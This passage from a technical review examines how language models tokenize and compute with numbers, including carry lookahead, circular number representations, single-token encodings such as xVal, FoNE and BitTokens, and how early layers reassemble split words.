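2. The tens digits add up to 4 + 5 = 9. This produces a carry only if there is also a carry from the units.
3. The units are 7 + 5 = 12, so there is one. It raises the tens to 10, which in turn carries into the hundreds.
4. The correct first digit is therefore 4, but a model that looks only at the tens can't choose between 3 and 4.

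If the model writes 3, it can't change that digit later, even if it gets the other two right. Baeumel and colleagues tested the shortcut on five sets of 100 problems. The scores are for the first digit of the answer.

| Type of problem | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units, stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 99% |
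| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 86% |

Both models had trouble only when the tens added up to 9. Llama 3, which writes all three digits in one token, scored 99% or 100% on every set.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model using the shortcut would get 97.4% of first digits right, close to the actual scores of 94.6% to 98.0%. They assume it guesses only when two digits sum to 9, which they count as one case in 19 because two digits can have 19 different sums. But the sums aren't equally likely. Two random digits sum to 9 in 10% of cases, so a model that guessed in those cases would get only 95% of first digits right.

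Gemma did better than that, and both models were right far more than half the time on the problems where the tens digits add up to 9. A fixed preference for one answer can't explain this, because it would raise the score on one of the two hard sets and lower it on the other. The models must therefore have some information about the units digits. The shortcut correctly predicts which problems are hard, but the models solve them more often than it predicts.

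With more numbers to add, carries can be larger and more of them are uncertain. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3, depending on the units. The same uncertainty affects nine of the 37 possible sums of four digits. After one solved example, Gemma got the first digit right in 90.7% of four-number additions and Mistral in 81.4%, compared with a predicted 87.8%. Gemma got the whole answer right only 54.5% of the time. Llama 3's accuracy on whole answers dropped from 99.9% for two numbers to 59.9% for four.

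Longer numbers still have the lookahead problem with three-digit tokens, but in a different place. In 111382 + 111634 = 223016, Llama 3 has to write `223` before `016`, and the last digit of `223` depends on a carry from the second group of digits. The first digits of that group add up to 3 + 6 = 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the next column. In problems like this one, Llama 3's accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply. It did not drop this way when the first digits of the second group produced the carry themselves. GPT-3.5's off-by-one errors were also in the last digit of a token.

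On ordinary additions of two three-digit numbers, without a solved example, Llama 3 got 99.2% right, Gemma 96.5% and Mistral 93.4%. The small models showed the opposite pattern, with whole-number answers being less accurate. The three models differ in much more than their tokenizers, but the lookahead results suggest a possible reason. A three-digit token is harder to learn to produce, but the model has to account for every carry within those three digits before it writes anything. With single-digit tokens, the model writes the first digit after computing only part of the rest. Baeumel and colleagues didn't test whether larger models look further ahead.

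### Separate pathways for units, tens and hundreds

Although Llama 3 reads and writes 578 as a single token, it seems to compute each digit separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons (individual computing units in the network) whose activity depended on the digits in only one column. For example, a neuron that responded similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 was probably involved in computing 7 + 1.

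To test whether the answer depends on these neurons, the researchers copied neuron activity from one problem into another. In one example, while the model was solving 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of its units neurons with the activity from 261 + 512 = 773. The model's answer changed to 573, which combines the units digit of the second answer with the other two digits of the first.

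In Llama 3 8B, the swap produced the intended answer in 51% of 200 pairs of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. Baeumel and colleagues found part of the mechanism, but other parts of the network must also contribute, especially in the larger model. The three pathways were also large. In Llama 3 8B, they together included on average about 60% of the neurons in the layers the researchers examined.

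These tests used only problems without carries. In another test, they copied the units activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. This mainly made 572 more likely, which has the new units digit but no carry into the tens. The units neurons therefore don't seem to pass the carry on, and some other part of the network probably handles it.

The pathways depend on the tokenizer. Baeumel and colleagues examined Gemma 2 9B, which has single-digit tokens, at the point where it has to write only the hundreds digit. They found a large hundreds pathway, a tens pathway present for only a few layers, and no units pathway. This fits the idea that the model computes the digit it is about to write, plus enough of the next column to estimate the carry. But a model normally reads and writes with the same tokenizer, so the comparison can't show whether the difference comes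 from how the model reads numbers or how it writes them.

### Numbers on a helix

Models with whole-number tokens often represent numbers as positions on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how three models add numbers from 0 to 99: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the hidden state for a number *a* contains a part that follows this pattern:

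- one value that increases steadily with *a*
- for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100, a pair of values cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), which give a position on a circle.

A circle combined with a steady increase forms a helix. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit, such as 7, 17 and 27, share a position. The circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones.

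This arrangement allows a model to add by rotation, as on a clock face. For 47 + 38, the rotation on the circle with period 10 starts at 7 and moves eight steps, past 0 to 5, the last digit of 85. On the circle with period 100, the same addition leads to position 85. The model can compute the new position from the two old ones with formulas such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

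To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a problem, then inserted a hidden state for the original number. In GPT-J, inserting the real hidden state raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. An artificial one built only from the helix raised it by 7.21, and one built from powers of the number (*a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on) raised it by 3.09. When they assigned the numbers to the helix in random order, the effect disappeared.

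"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" traces the full process only in GPT-J, which solved 80.5% of the problems. Layers 9 to 14 copy the two numbers to the last position, layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

All the numbers in these tests were single tokens. The study didn't cover models like Gemma and Qwen, which have no token for 47 and would have to either combine `4` and `7` first or add the digits separately. Even in GPT-J, the pattern breaks at 100, and three-digit numbers are represented differently.

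Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied the embeddings of the 1,000 number tokens in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2. Earlier probes had recovered only approximate values from the embeddings. Their new probe, which detects wave-like patterns, recovered the exact value almost every time in most of the models, even for numbers that were not in the probe's training data.

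Imprecise embeddings can cause addition errors. In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe decoded the tokens `0`, `4`, `977` and `999` incorrectly. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted these four embeddings to fit the general pattern, the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. But a model can add well without this pattern. The embeddings of OLMo 2 32B hardly follow it, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong.

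All the answers in these additions were also single tokens. Llama 3 8B got 0.24% of them wrong and Phi 4 got none wrong, while the smallest OLMo 2 model got 22.2% wrong. Evidently, a large enough model with enough training doesn't have the difficulty with single-token answers that the small experimental models had.

### Addition modulo 1,000

When an answer is too long for one token, the model has a different task. If the digit groups line up, it adds the groups in each position and writes only the last three digits of the result. In 2,750 + 1,480 = 4,230, the last groups add up to 750 + 480 = 1,230. The model has to write `230` and carry the 1 into the first group. Mathematicians call this addition *modulo* 1,000, because only the remainder after division by 1,000 counts. For each group, with *a* and *b* as the two numbers to add:

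output token = (*a* + *b* + carry) mod 1,000, where the carry is 0 or 1.

After 999 the result starts again at 0, as on a circle. To test whether this leads models to represent numbers on circles, *Convergent Evolution* trained models with 300 million parameters from scratch on addition alone, using two optimizers (the methods that adjust a model during training). With numbers of up to nine digits, both optimizers produced clear circular patterns. Probes could read almost perfectly whether a number was even, its remainder after division by 5, and its last digit.

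With three-digit numbers, the sums never exceeded 999, so every answer was a single token and nothing wrapped around. The representations now varied with the optimizer and the random starting point, and the same probes did no better than chance. With one optimizer, a model learned to solve new problems from one starting point but not from another. The whole-number models in Baeumel's experiment were similarly unreliable.

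The same study found that models can also learn circles from ordinary text, partly from the contexts in which numbers appear. When the researchers swapped the numbers between texts, the probe's score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29, where 0 is chance. A model like Llama 3 can therefore learn circles even if it rarely sees long additions.

A regular pattern in the embeddings doesn't prove that a model can use it. When trained on the same text, an LSTM (an older type of neural network) had an even stronger pattern that repeated every ten numbers than a transformer (the standard design for language models). But the probe couldn't recover the last digit from the LSTM. The pattern probably reflects how often numbers occur in text, since the frequencies alone show the same cycle.

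### Comparisons that leave out the tokenizer

Two models' arithmetic scores may differ partly because of their tokenizers. To see whether researchers account for this, *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* surveyed 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning from four major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025.

| What the paper did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Stated how the models tokenize numbers | 11 |
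| Compared single-digit and multi-digit models without saying so | 83 |
| Tested only one kind of model, without giving a reason | 20 |
| Used models whose tokenization was unclear | 6 |

So 69% of the papers made comparisons across tokenization schemes without mentioning it. Their conclusions may still be right. The survey didn't estimate how much the tokenizers affected the scores, and the effect may often be small. The survey also searched for papers by words in their titles, so it probably missed some.

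The survey may understate the problem because it divides models into only two groups. For example, it wouldn't count a paper comparing GPT-2 with Llama 3 as a comparison across schemes, although the two models split long numbers very differently.

Current models also go through further training that may change the tokenizer's effect. In reinforcement learning, for example, the training signal often depends on whether the final answer is correct rather than on each token separately. The small-model experiment included neither reinforcement learning nor written reasoning, so it can't show how much the output split still matters in models that use them.

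## Giving every number a single token

Single-digit and three-digit tokens both split long numbers, so the model has to put the parts back together. Some researchers avoid this by giving every number one token, however long the number is. No vocabulary can hold an entry for every possible number, so these schemes replace each number in the text with the same special number token. A formula then adds the value to that token's embedding. The schemes differ most in this formula and in how they turn the model's output back into a number.

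### xVal: scaling one token by the value

*xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) uses the simplest formula, multiplying the number token's embedding by the number itself, so 2 enters the network as twice the embedding and 2.1 as slightly more. When the model generates the number token, a separate output called the number head supplies the value. Training penalizes the squared difference between this value and the correct one.

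With this encoding, a small change in a number can cause only a small change in the network's input, which suits measurements. Golkar and colleagues trained models with 43.5 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits, in which the time between two steps was always 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and tested them on step sizes in between. Most of the models with ordinary number tokens predicted only values from the training data, while xVal predicted values in between. In a temperature forecast, xVal had a slightly lower error than the best alternative (1.75 against 2.14) after less than half the training time.

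xVal is bad at reproducing exact numbers. In a test where the model only had to look up a number in a list and copy it, xVal got three significant figures right 6% of the time and two figures 55% of the time. A model with a separate token for each three-figure value and power of ten got 99.9% right.

xVal also works only for a narrow range of values. Networks rescale the list of numbers at each position to a standard size, which removes most of the difference between a large multiple of the embedding and an even larger one. xVal therefore has to scale all values to between −5 and 5 first.

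### FoNE: one circle for each digit

Language models that have a token for each number up to 999 often learn to place these numbers on circles. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, build the circles into the encoding, so that they also work for longer numbers. The pairs of cosines and sines are the same as in GPT-J's helix, but the periods are 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. For 347, the points are:

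| Period | Remainder of 347 | Part of a full turn | Cosine and sine | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.7 | −0.309, −0.951 | 7 |
| 100 | 47 | 0.47 | −0.982, 0.187 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 347 | 0.347 | −0.572, 0.820 | 3 |

Each digit is the first decimal of the number's position on one of the circles, measured as a fraction of a turn. On the circle with period 100, for example, 347 lies at 0.47 of a turn, so the tens digit is 4. In principle, the position on the largest circle, with period 1,000, is enough to identify the whole number, but 347 and 348 are only 0.36 degrees apart there, too close for a network to tell apart reliably. Digits after the decimal point use circles with periods of 1, 0.1 and so on.

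To decode a number, FoNE takes two values per digit from the final hidden state and compares them with ten evenly spaced points representing the digits 0 to 9. It chooses the digit whose point is closest. The model produces all the digits in one forward pass, as with a whole-number token, but each digit has its own loss, as with single-digit tokens.

Zhou and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic alone. On additions of six-digit decimals, a model with FoNE reached 99% accuracy after 6,400 examples, while one with ordinary tokens needed 409,600. On multiplications with products of up to eight digits, accuracy was 98.6% with FoNE, 81.2% with single-digit tokens and 8.1% with Llama 3's three-digit tokens. When the circles had periods based on 5 instead of 10, the digits 2 and 7 shared a position, and accuracy on decimal addition fell from 100% to 1.5%.

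### BitTokens: the binary form of a number

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, use the 64-bit format in which computers normally store decimals. The encoding of 6.5 works as follows:

1. In binary, 6.5 is 110.1, which stands for 4 + 2 + ½.
2. Moving the point two places to the left gives 1.101 × 2². As a check, binary 1.101 is 1 + ½ + ⅛ = 1.625, and 1.625 × 4 = 6.5.
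3. The first bit holds the sign, which is 0 for a positive number.
4. The next 11 bits hold the exponent plus 1,023. Here that is 1,025, or 10000000001 in binary.
5. The last 52 bits hold the digits after the point, 101 followed by 49 zeros. The format leaves out the 1 before the point because it is always there.

Each bit becomes one value in the encoding, −1 for a 0 and 1 for a 1. BitTokens also includes the bits of the reciprocal, 1/6.5, to make division easier. To read out a number, the model computes a probability for each of the 64 bits and sets the bit to 1 if the probability is above 0.5.

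Each bit has its own loss, so an answer closer to the right number can be penalized more than one further away. If the right answer is 7 (0111 as a plain binary integer), the answer 8 (1000) has four wrong bits and the answer 3 (0011) has only one, although 8 is closer. Kreitner and colleagues found that the models could learn despite this.

Kreitner and colleagues chose bits over circles because bits make multiplication easier. FoNE's circles allow addition by rotation, without any carrying, but offer no such shortcut for multiplication. Kreitner and colleagues argue that a network must recover the digits from the circles, do something equivalent to long multiplication, and then convert the result back. With BitTokens, the network can use the bits directly by adding the exponents, multiplying the parts after them and combining the signs.

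### Comparing the encodings

Kreitner and colleagues trained models with 117 million parameters on a mix of web text and six number tasks, with 10 billion tokens in total and 30 million examples available for each task. The numbers ranged from 10<sup>−14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> in size and had up to 15 significant digits. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers:

| Task | Three-digit groups | Single digits | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
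|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the minimum or maximum | 99.1 | 99.1 | 0.1 | 85.9 | 99.9 |
| Find the right interval | 99.3 | 99.2 | 32.4 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Sort up to five numbers | 92.7 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 57.4 | 99.8 |
| Add or subtract | 92.6 | 96.2 | 0.2 | 76.7 | 97.7 |
| Multiply | 29.0 | 78.4 | 3.0 | 16.4 | 97.8 |
| Divide | 37.9 | 51.4 | 1.3 | 13.6 | 98.2 |

FoNE did far worse at multiplication than in its own paper, probably because the numbers were much longer. xVal had to fit a huge range of numbers between −5 and 5, so Kreitner and colleagues gave it the numbers' logarithms, although its designers had not intended this.

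BitTokens' lead depends on two kinds of help. One is training on examples ordered from easy to hard, which all the models had but BitTokens needed most. In Kreitner and colleagues' tests, BitTokens' multiplication score fell from 0.991 to 0.385 without this ordering, below the 0.484 for single-digit tokens. The score is roughly the share of the 15 significant digits that a model gets right before its first error.

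The other is the reciprocal, which ordinary software computes before the network starts, so the network can divide by multiplying. In models trained only on division, BitTokens scored 0.995 with the reciprocal and 0.351 without it, compared with 0.773 for single-digit tokens.

Single-digit tokens gave much better results at multiplication than three-digit tokens. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason, but results from the small addition models suggest that a separate loss for each digit is easier to learn from than a choice among 1,000 tokens. Single-digit tokens also gave the model more computation, since it generated about 18 output tokens per multiplication instead of 10.

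Both ordinary schemes clearly beat all the single-token ones on only one task, computing the mean of two to five numbers. In models trained only on this task, three-digit groups scored 0.976 and single digits 0.965, against 0.534 for BitTokens, 0.444 for FoNE and 0.060 for xVal. To compute a mean, a model has to add up the whole list and then divide. A model that writes its answer in several tokens can spread this work over several forward passes, while a single-token model has only one, which probably explains the gap. None of the schemes worked well for standard deviations or powers, where the best scores were 0.420 and 0.450.

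### Existing models need long reasoning

Kreitner and colleagues also gave eight existing language models 500 problems of each kind. They told the models not to use a calculator, but couldn't check whether the commercial ones obeyed. Nearly all the models could compare and sort numbers. For calculations, the result depended on how much reasoning they wrote, as GPT-5's exact answers show:

| Task | Minimal reasoning | Maximal reasoning | Average tokens with maximal reasoning |
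|---|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract | 76.6% | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| Multiply | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Divide | 6.6% | 91.4% | 16,165 |
| Mean | 33.2% | 73.8% | 3,613 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8% | 34.4% | 19,709 |

The small BitTokens model matched GPT-5's best multiplication score with about two output tokens per problem, although it had trained on millions of such problems. Kreitner and colleagues say that splitting numbers makes the long reasoning worse. Their results don't establish this, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which splits numbers into single digits, wrote more tokens per multiplication than GPT-5 and got only 42.2% right. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

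### Adding the value to ordinary digits

Some proposals from 2026 keep the digit tokens and add information about the number's size. Dutulescu and colleagues put an extra token in front of each number and use a small network to compute that token's embedding from the number's value. In "14 apples", the model receives a token for the value 14, followed by the digits 1 and 4. When the model is writing a number, the value isn't known yet, so the model estimates the embedding from its hidden state before it writes the digits.

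They tested this in a GPT-2 model trained from scratch on number tasks with up to seven digits. The share of exact answers rose from 68.7% to 72.4% overall, from 24.5% to 36.7% for multiplication and from 46.4% to 64.6% for division into fractions. A rival method, which writes the number of digits before each number, scored lower overall but got 54.5% of multiplications right. The extra token doubles the cost of training. The vocabulary contained only what the tasks required, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with ordinary text.

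Sadeghi, Momtazi and Safabakhsh (2026), in *Neural Isomorphic Fields*, trained an encoder together with two small networks that add and multiply the encoded numbers. They then built these networks into a language model, which solved 39.7% of word problems with 14- to 20-digit numbers, compared with 12.0% with the networks switched off.

The scheme in *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (Chetverina, 2026) exists only as a proposal. It groups digits in threes from the right and labels each group with its size, so 1234567 becomes `1m` `234k` `567`. Each group after the decimal point also gets its own label, so 0.0045 becomes `0` `.` `004p` `500pp`. Commas also group digits from the right, but they don't label the groups, so a model has to count them to know whether 234 means thousands or millions.

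The labels could be ten separate tokens, or the vocabulary could have up to 10,000 new tokens that each combine a group with its label. Chetverina reports no experiments. The evidence from commas makes it plausible that the grouping would help with addition, but nobody has shown that the labels provide any further benefit.

### Losses that take distance into account

Another approach is to leave the tokens alone and change the training loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, does not depend on how close a wrong digit is to the right one. If the right digit is 5, a model that gives half its probability to 5 and half to 6 has the same loss as one that gives half to 5 and half to 9.

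Zausinger and colleagues introduced the Number Token Loss in 2025 to correct this. As *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes it, one version takes the average of the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = (correct digit − average predicted digit)²

The first model's average is 5.5, so its penalty is 0.25. The second model's average is 7, and its penalty is 4. But a model that gives half its probability to 4 and half to 6 also has an average of 5, so this version doesn't penalize it, even though it gives no probability to 5. Another version avoids this by measuring how far the probability lies from the correct digit.

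Neither version accounts for a digit's place in the number. *MoMaTune* (2026) gives the example of 0.4271, where raising the first decimal by one changes the value by 23.4% and raising the fourth changes it by 0.0234%. With single-digit tokens, both errors can have the same penalty. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (2025) therefore adds a loss for the value of the whole number. If the right answer is 2.98, such a loss penalizes 3.00 less than 1.98, even though 1.98 has only one wrong digit.

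Evidence on the benefit is mixed. *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests predictions of households' economic behavior, reports better numerical predictions after training with the Number Token Loss, with about 1% more computation. But *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025), which studies models that locate buttons and other items on a screen, found that a similar method mattered little in large-scale training. These losses are best suited to estimates, because in something like an account number, a digit that is off by one is as wrong as any other incorrect digit.

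### What a single token costs

All the single-token schemes have limited precision. BitTokens can store about 16 decimal digits, so it changes 9,007,199,254,740,993 to 9,007,199,254,740,992. FoNE is limited to 15 digits when it starts from the same computer format. Zhou and colleagues avoid this limit by encoding longer numbers in blocks of five digits, and a model using such blocks added numbers of up to 60 digits with an average accuracy of 97.4%. BitTokens has by far the widest range, up to about 10<sup>308</sup>.

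Single-token outputs also handle uncertainty badly. An ordinary model that assigns equal probability to 199 and 200 can pick 1 or 2 as the first digit and then choose the other digits to match. FoNE picks all three digits at once, so it could produce 299 or 100. BitTokens has the same problem with bits. xVal can only give one value. Golkar and colleagues suspect this is why it did badly at estimating planets' masses, which were very uncertain given the data.

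Many strings of digits aren't quantities. The published rule that Kreitner and colleagues' software uses to find numbers in text splits the date 2024-12-05 into 2024, −12, −0 and 5, because it treats the hyphens as minus signs and separates the leading zero. The postcode 02134 becomes 0 and 2134. Software versions 3.1 and 3.10 are different, but they become the same number. Chetverina's scheme also merges 0.1 and 0.10 unless it adds a token for the original length.

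Numbers can have meanings that have little to do with their size. In an ordinary vocabulary, 747 may have its own embedding, which can reflect that it is a type of aircraft. If all numbers share one token, later layers have to make this connection from the encoded value. Zhou and colleagues expect large models to do this for calendar years, but they didn't test it. Kreitner and colleagues found that using a single token didn't harm their small model's predictions of web text, but they leave open how well a larger model would remember numerical facts. They also note that a production model would need a way to determine how many decimals to write and when to keep the original formatting.

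An existing model can't simply switch to a new encoding, because it wasn't trained on the new inputs and has no output that produces bits or points on a circle. Golkar, Zhou, Kreitner and their colleagues all trained their models from scratch, and Zhou and colleagues list adding FoNE to an existing model as future work.

No large production model is known to use any of these encodings. *MoMaTune*, from October 2026, lists Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 among the models with single-digit tokens. DeepSeek-V4 also uses ordinary digit tokens, and the pattern of Claude Opus 4.1's addition errors suggests that it does too. Models that can call a calculator have less need for a new encoding, though Kreitner and colleagues object that each call takes time and can go wrong.

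Specialized systems may be an easier place to start, because their designers know which numbers are quantities. For example, *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) describes a product recommender whose language model receives prices encoded as sines and cosines, much as in FoNE.

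## How models join word fragments back together

Tokenizers split many words as badly as they split numbers. Llama 2, for example, splits "northeastern" into `n` `ort` `he` `astern`, and none of these tokens means north or east (Feucht, Atkinson et al., 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). Models still handle most such words well without any special encoding. Their early layers combine the fragments into a hidden state that represents the whole word, a process researchers call *detokenization*.

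### Reading the word from its last fragment

A language model can use only the current and earlier tokens, so it doesn't have the whole word until it reaches the last fragment. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for the word in the hidden state at that fragment. Most of their tests used Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers.

They began with words that have their own token and split them artificially, for example by replacing `cats` with `ca` and `ts`. After each layer, they compared the hidden state at `ts` with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. If `cats` was the closest, they counted the word as recovered. They did the same with misspelled words, such as "develoment", which the tokenizer splits into `de`, `vel` and `oment`.

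A word without its own token has no embedding to compare the hidden state with. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state at the last fragment and inserted it into a new prompt, in which they asked the model to repeat a word twice. They counted the word as recovered if the model wrote out all of its fragments.

| Input | Recovered at the best layers | Recovered at any layer |
|---|---|---|
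| Known word, split artificially | over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
| Known word, misspelled | about 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
| Word without its own token | 64% (layers 5–7) | 77.4% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the other two because it comes from a different test. In all three cases, recovery peaked and then declined in later layers, possibly because the hidden state was starting to represent the next token instead. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B showed similar patterns.

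Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the model was only reacting to fragments that often occur together. They made nonwords by shuffling the fragments of real words, keeping typical endings such as `ing` at the end. A simple classifier could tell words from nonwords with 89% accuracy using the layer 13 hidden state over the last fragment. Using the second-to-last fragment of longer words, its accuracy was only 61%, although these fragments occur together just as often. The difference therefore seems to depend on the word being complete. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an *inner lexicon*, a store of known words larger than its vocabulary.

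### Gathering the fragments, then retrieving the word

Each layer has two main parts. *Attention* brings in information from earlier positions, and a *feed-forward network* then processes each position separately. Kaplan and colleagues propose that detokenization relies first on attention and then on the feed-forward networks. They illustrate this with "unhappiness":

1. The tokenizer splits the word into `un`, `h` and `appiness`, and each fragment starts with its own embedding.
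2. In layers 1 and 2, attention carries information from `un` and `h` to the position of `appiness`.
3. In the next few layers, the feed-forward networks add updates that move this hidden state towards the representation of "unhappiness".
4. The hidden state over `appiness` now stands for the whole word. If an experimenter inserts it into the "repeat this word" prompt, the model writes `un` `h` `appiness`.

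Attention measurements are consistent with the second step. Across 5,571 two-token words, the last fragment attended much more to the first in layers 1 and 2 than a single-token word did to the token before it. In later layers, this attention fell by up to 90%. To test the third step, Kaplan and colleagues decoded the feed-forward updates for misspelled words. In 70% of cases, an update matched the correct word, usually a few layers before the hidden state did.

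Some of the first step is visible in a model's weights, without running the model at all. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, broke down the formula for attention in the first layer of GPT-2. One term depends on how well the current token *i* matches an earlier token *j*:

affinity = *e*<sub>i</sub> *W* *e*<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup> / (σ<sub>i</sub> σ<sub>j</sub>)

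Here *e*<sub>i</sub> and *e*<sub>j</sub> are the two embeddings, *W* is a table of trained weights, and the σ values only adjust the scale. Each of the layer's 12 attention heads has its own *W*. Of all 50,257 tokens, head 7 gave `␣sap` (as in "sapiens") the highest affinity with `iens`, followed by `Al` ("Aliens"). The head's affinities also predicted which pairs of tokens are common in real text, with a score of 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other terms in the formula favor nearby tokens, so together the terms direct attention to fragments that are both close and likely to belong to the same word. The analysis covers only one layer of a small model, and it doesn't explain how the model avoids merging tokens that are already whole words.

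### Does the model use the recovered word?

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the model relies on the recovered word by deleting the feed-forward updates that matched it. For words such as "eating", split into `eat` and `ing`, this reduced recovery from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random updates had almost no effect.

They then asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. It got 88% right normally, 74% with random updates deleted, and 41% without the updates that matched the country's name. Deleting random updates also lowered accuracy, but most of the drop to 41% came from losing the name.

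Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested a more extreme split, with every character as a separate token. Accuracy on easy science questions fell by only 3.5 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and 2.3 points for Qwen2.5 7B, but by 35.8 points for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. When Yang and colleagues removed the component of the hidden states that pointed towards each whole word, accuracy dropped substantially, but only if they began in the early layers. When they blocked attention between the letters of a word in the early layers, accuracy also fell and they could decode fewer words.

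The share of words that can be decoded is a poor guide to how well a model copes with fragmented words. At their best layers, Llama recovered 69.9% of the original tokens and Qwen 53.8%, yet Llama lost far more accuracy. Most of Llama's recovery came in later layers, where removing the words had little effect. Only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in early layers, and those were the ones that affected its answers.

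*Inside the LLM Word Factory*, by Busigin and Pinter (2026), has the most precise test of the two steps. They artificially split known words in two and compared the hidden state over the last fragment, near the end of the network, with the one for the unsplit word. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, Llama 2 scored 0.91 for `po` `or` but only 0.48 for `err` `or`.

These two words end in the same token, so any difference at that position must come from the first fragment. Busigin and Pinter copied layer 1's attention output from the successful word into the failed one. This closed an average of 53% of the gap across 6,409 such pairs, so `err` `or` would end up about halfway towards "poor". The same swap had only about an eighth of the effect in ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat".

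Other pairs shared the same first fragment, such as `fo` `lder` (0.94) and `fo` `od` (0.51). For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the layer's feed-forward network closed 53%. Attention therefore supplies information about the first fragment, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last fragment.

### Lookup or calculation

It is less clear that the feed-forward networks look words up in a lexicon. Busigin and Pinter varied the strength of the layer-1 feed-forward output, and the similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 with the output switched off to 0.95 at normal strength. They argue that a lookup would have produced a sudden jump. But they changed the output after the network had computed it, so a stored word would also have appeared gradually. Kaplan and colleagues describe the lexicon as "soft", with several vectors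 combining to form a word.

Models may join fragments partly by simple arithmetic. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) added the hidden states of two fragments and applied the same rotation for every word. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, the correct whole word was often the closest match to the result. In Llama 3, the method hardly worked unless the model had processed both fragments together. It worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for root words such as "limit". Models probably also need to memorize some words, since `pat` and `rolling` don't suggest the meaning of "patrolling".

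### Why some splits fail

The same word can be easy or hard to reassemble depending on where the split falls. Busigin and Pinter give these examples, chosen from the words with the largest differences:

| Word | Good split | Similarity | Bad split | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | `sh` `own` | 0.96 | `show` `n` | 0.29 |
| median | `med` `ian` | 0.92 | `media` `n` | 0.26 |
| gender | `g` `ender` | 0.98 | `ge` `nder` | 0.36 |
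| cried | `c` `ried` | 0.92 | `cr` `ied` | 0.29 |

A split that makes grammatical sense isn't necessarily better. `show` `n` keeps the verb intact, but the model treats `n` as the start of a new word, and its most likely continuation is `ights`, as in "nights". Likewise, the model handles `ad` `vanced` well but continues `advance` `d` as if the `d` began a word like "draft" or "diet". A single letter could belong to thousands of words, which may be why it makes a bad last fragment, but that doesn't explain why the model also fails on `ge` `nder`.

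Bad splits also change what the model predicts. The model's top choice for the next token was the same as for the unsplit word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, but only 24% of the time in the lowest fifth. A linear probe at layer 2 could tell these two groups apart with a score of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences (0.5 is chance). A system could in principle use such a probe to flag a bad split before the model answers. The probe's test left out the middle three fifths, which would be harder to classify.

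Models need more layers to assemble words with more fragments. Llama 2 had mostly assembled two-token words by layer 2 and six-token words by layer 6. In the longer words, the middle fragments passed on information from the first. The two steps also appeared in eleven other models, but at different depths. Models that encode the relative distance between tokens, such as Llama 2 and Gemma 2, needed one to five layers for two-token words. Older designs such as GPT-2, which learn a separate vector for each position, needed five to ten.

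All of these words have their own token, because Busigin and Pinter needed the unsplit version for comparison. In normal use, the tokenizer wouldn't split them. Nobody has yet shown how often models fail in the same way on words that are normally split, such as rare words, technical terms and names.

### Adding recovered words to the vocabulary

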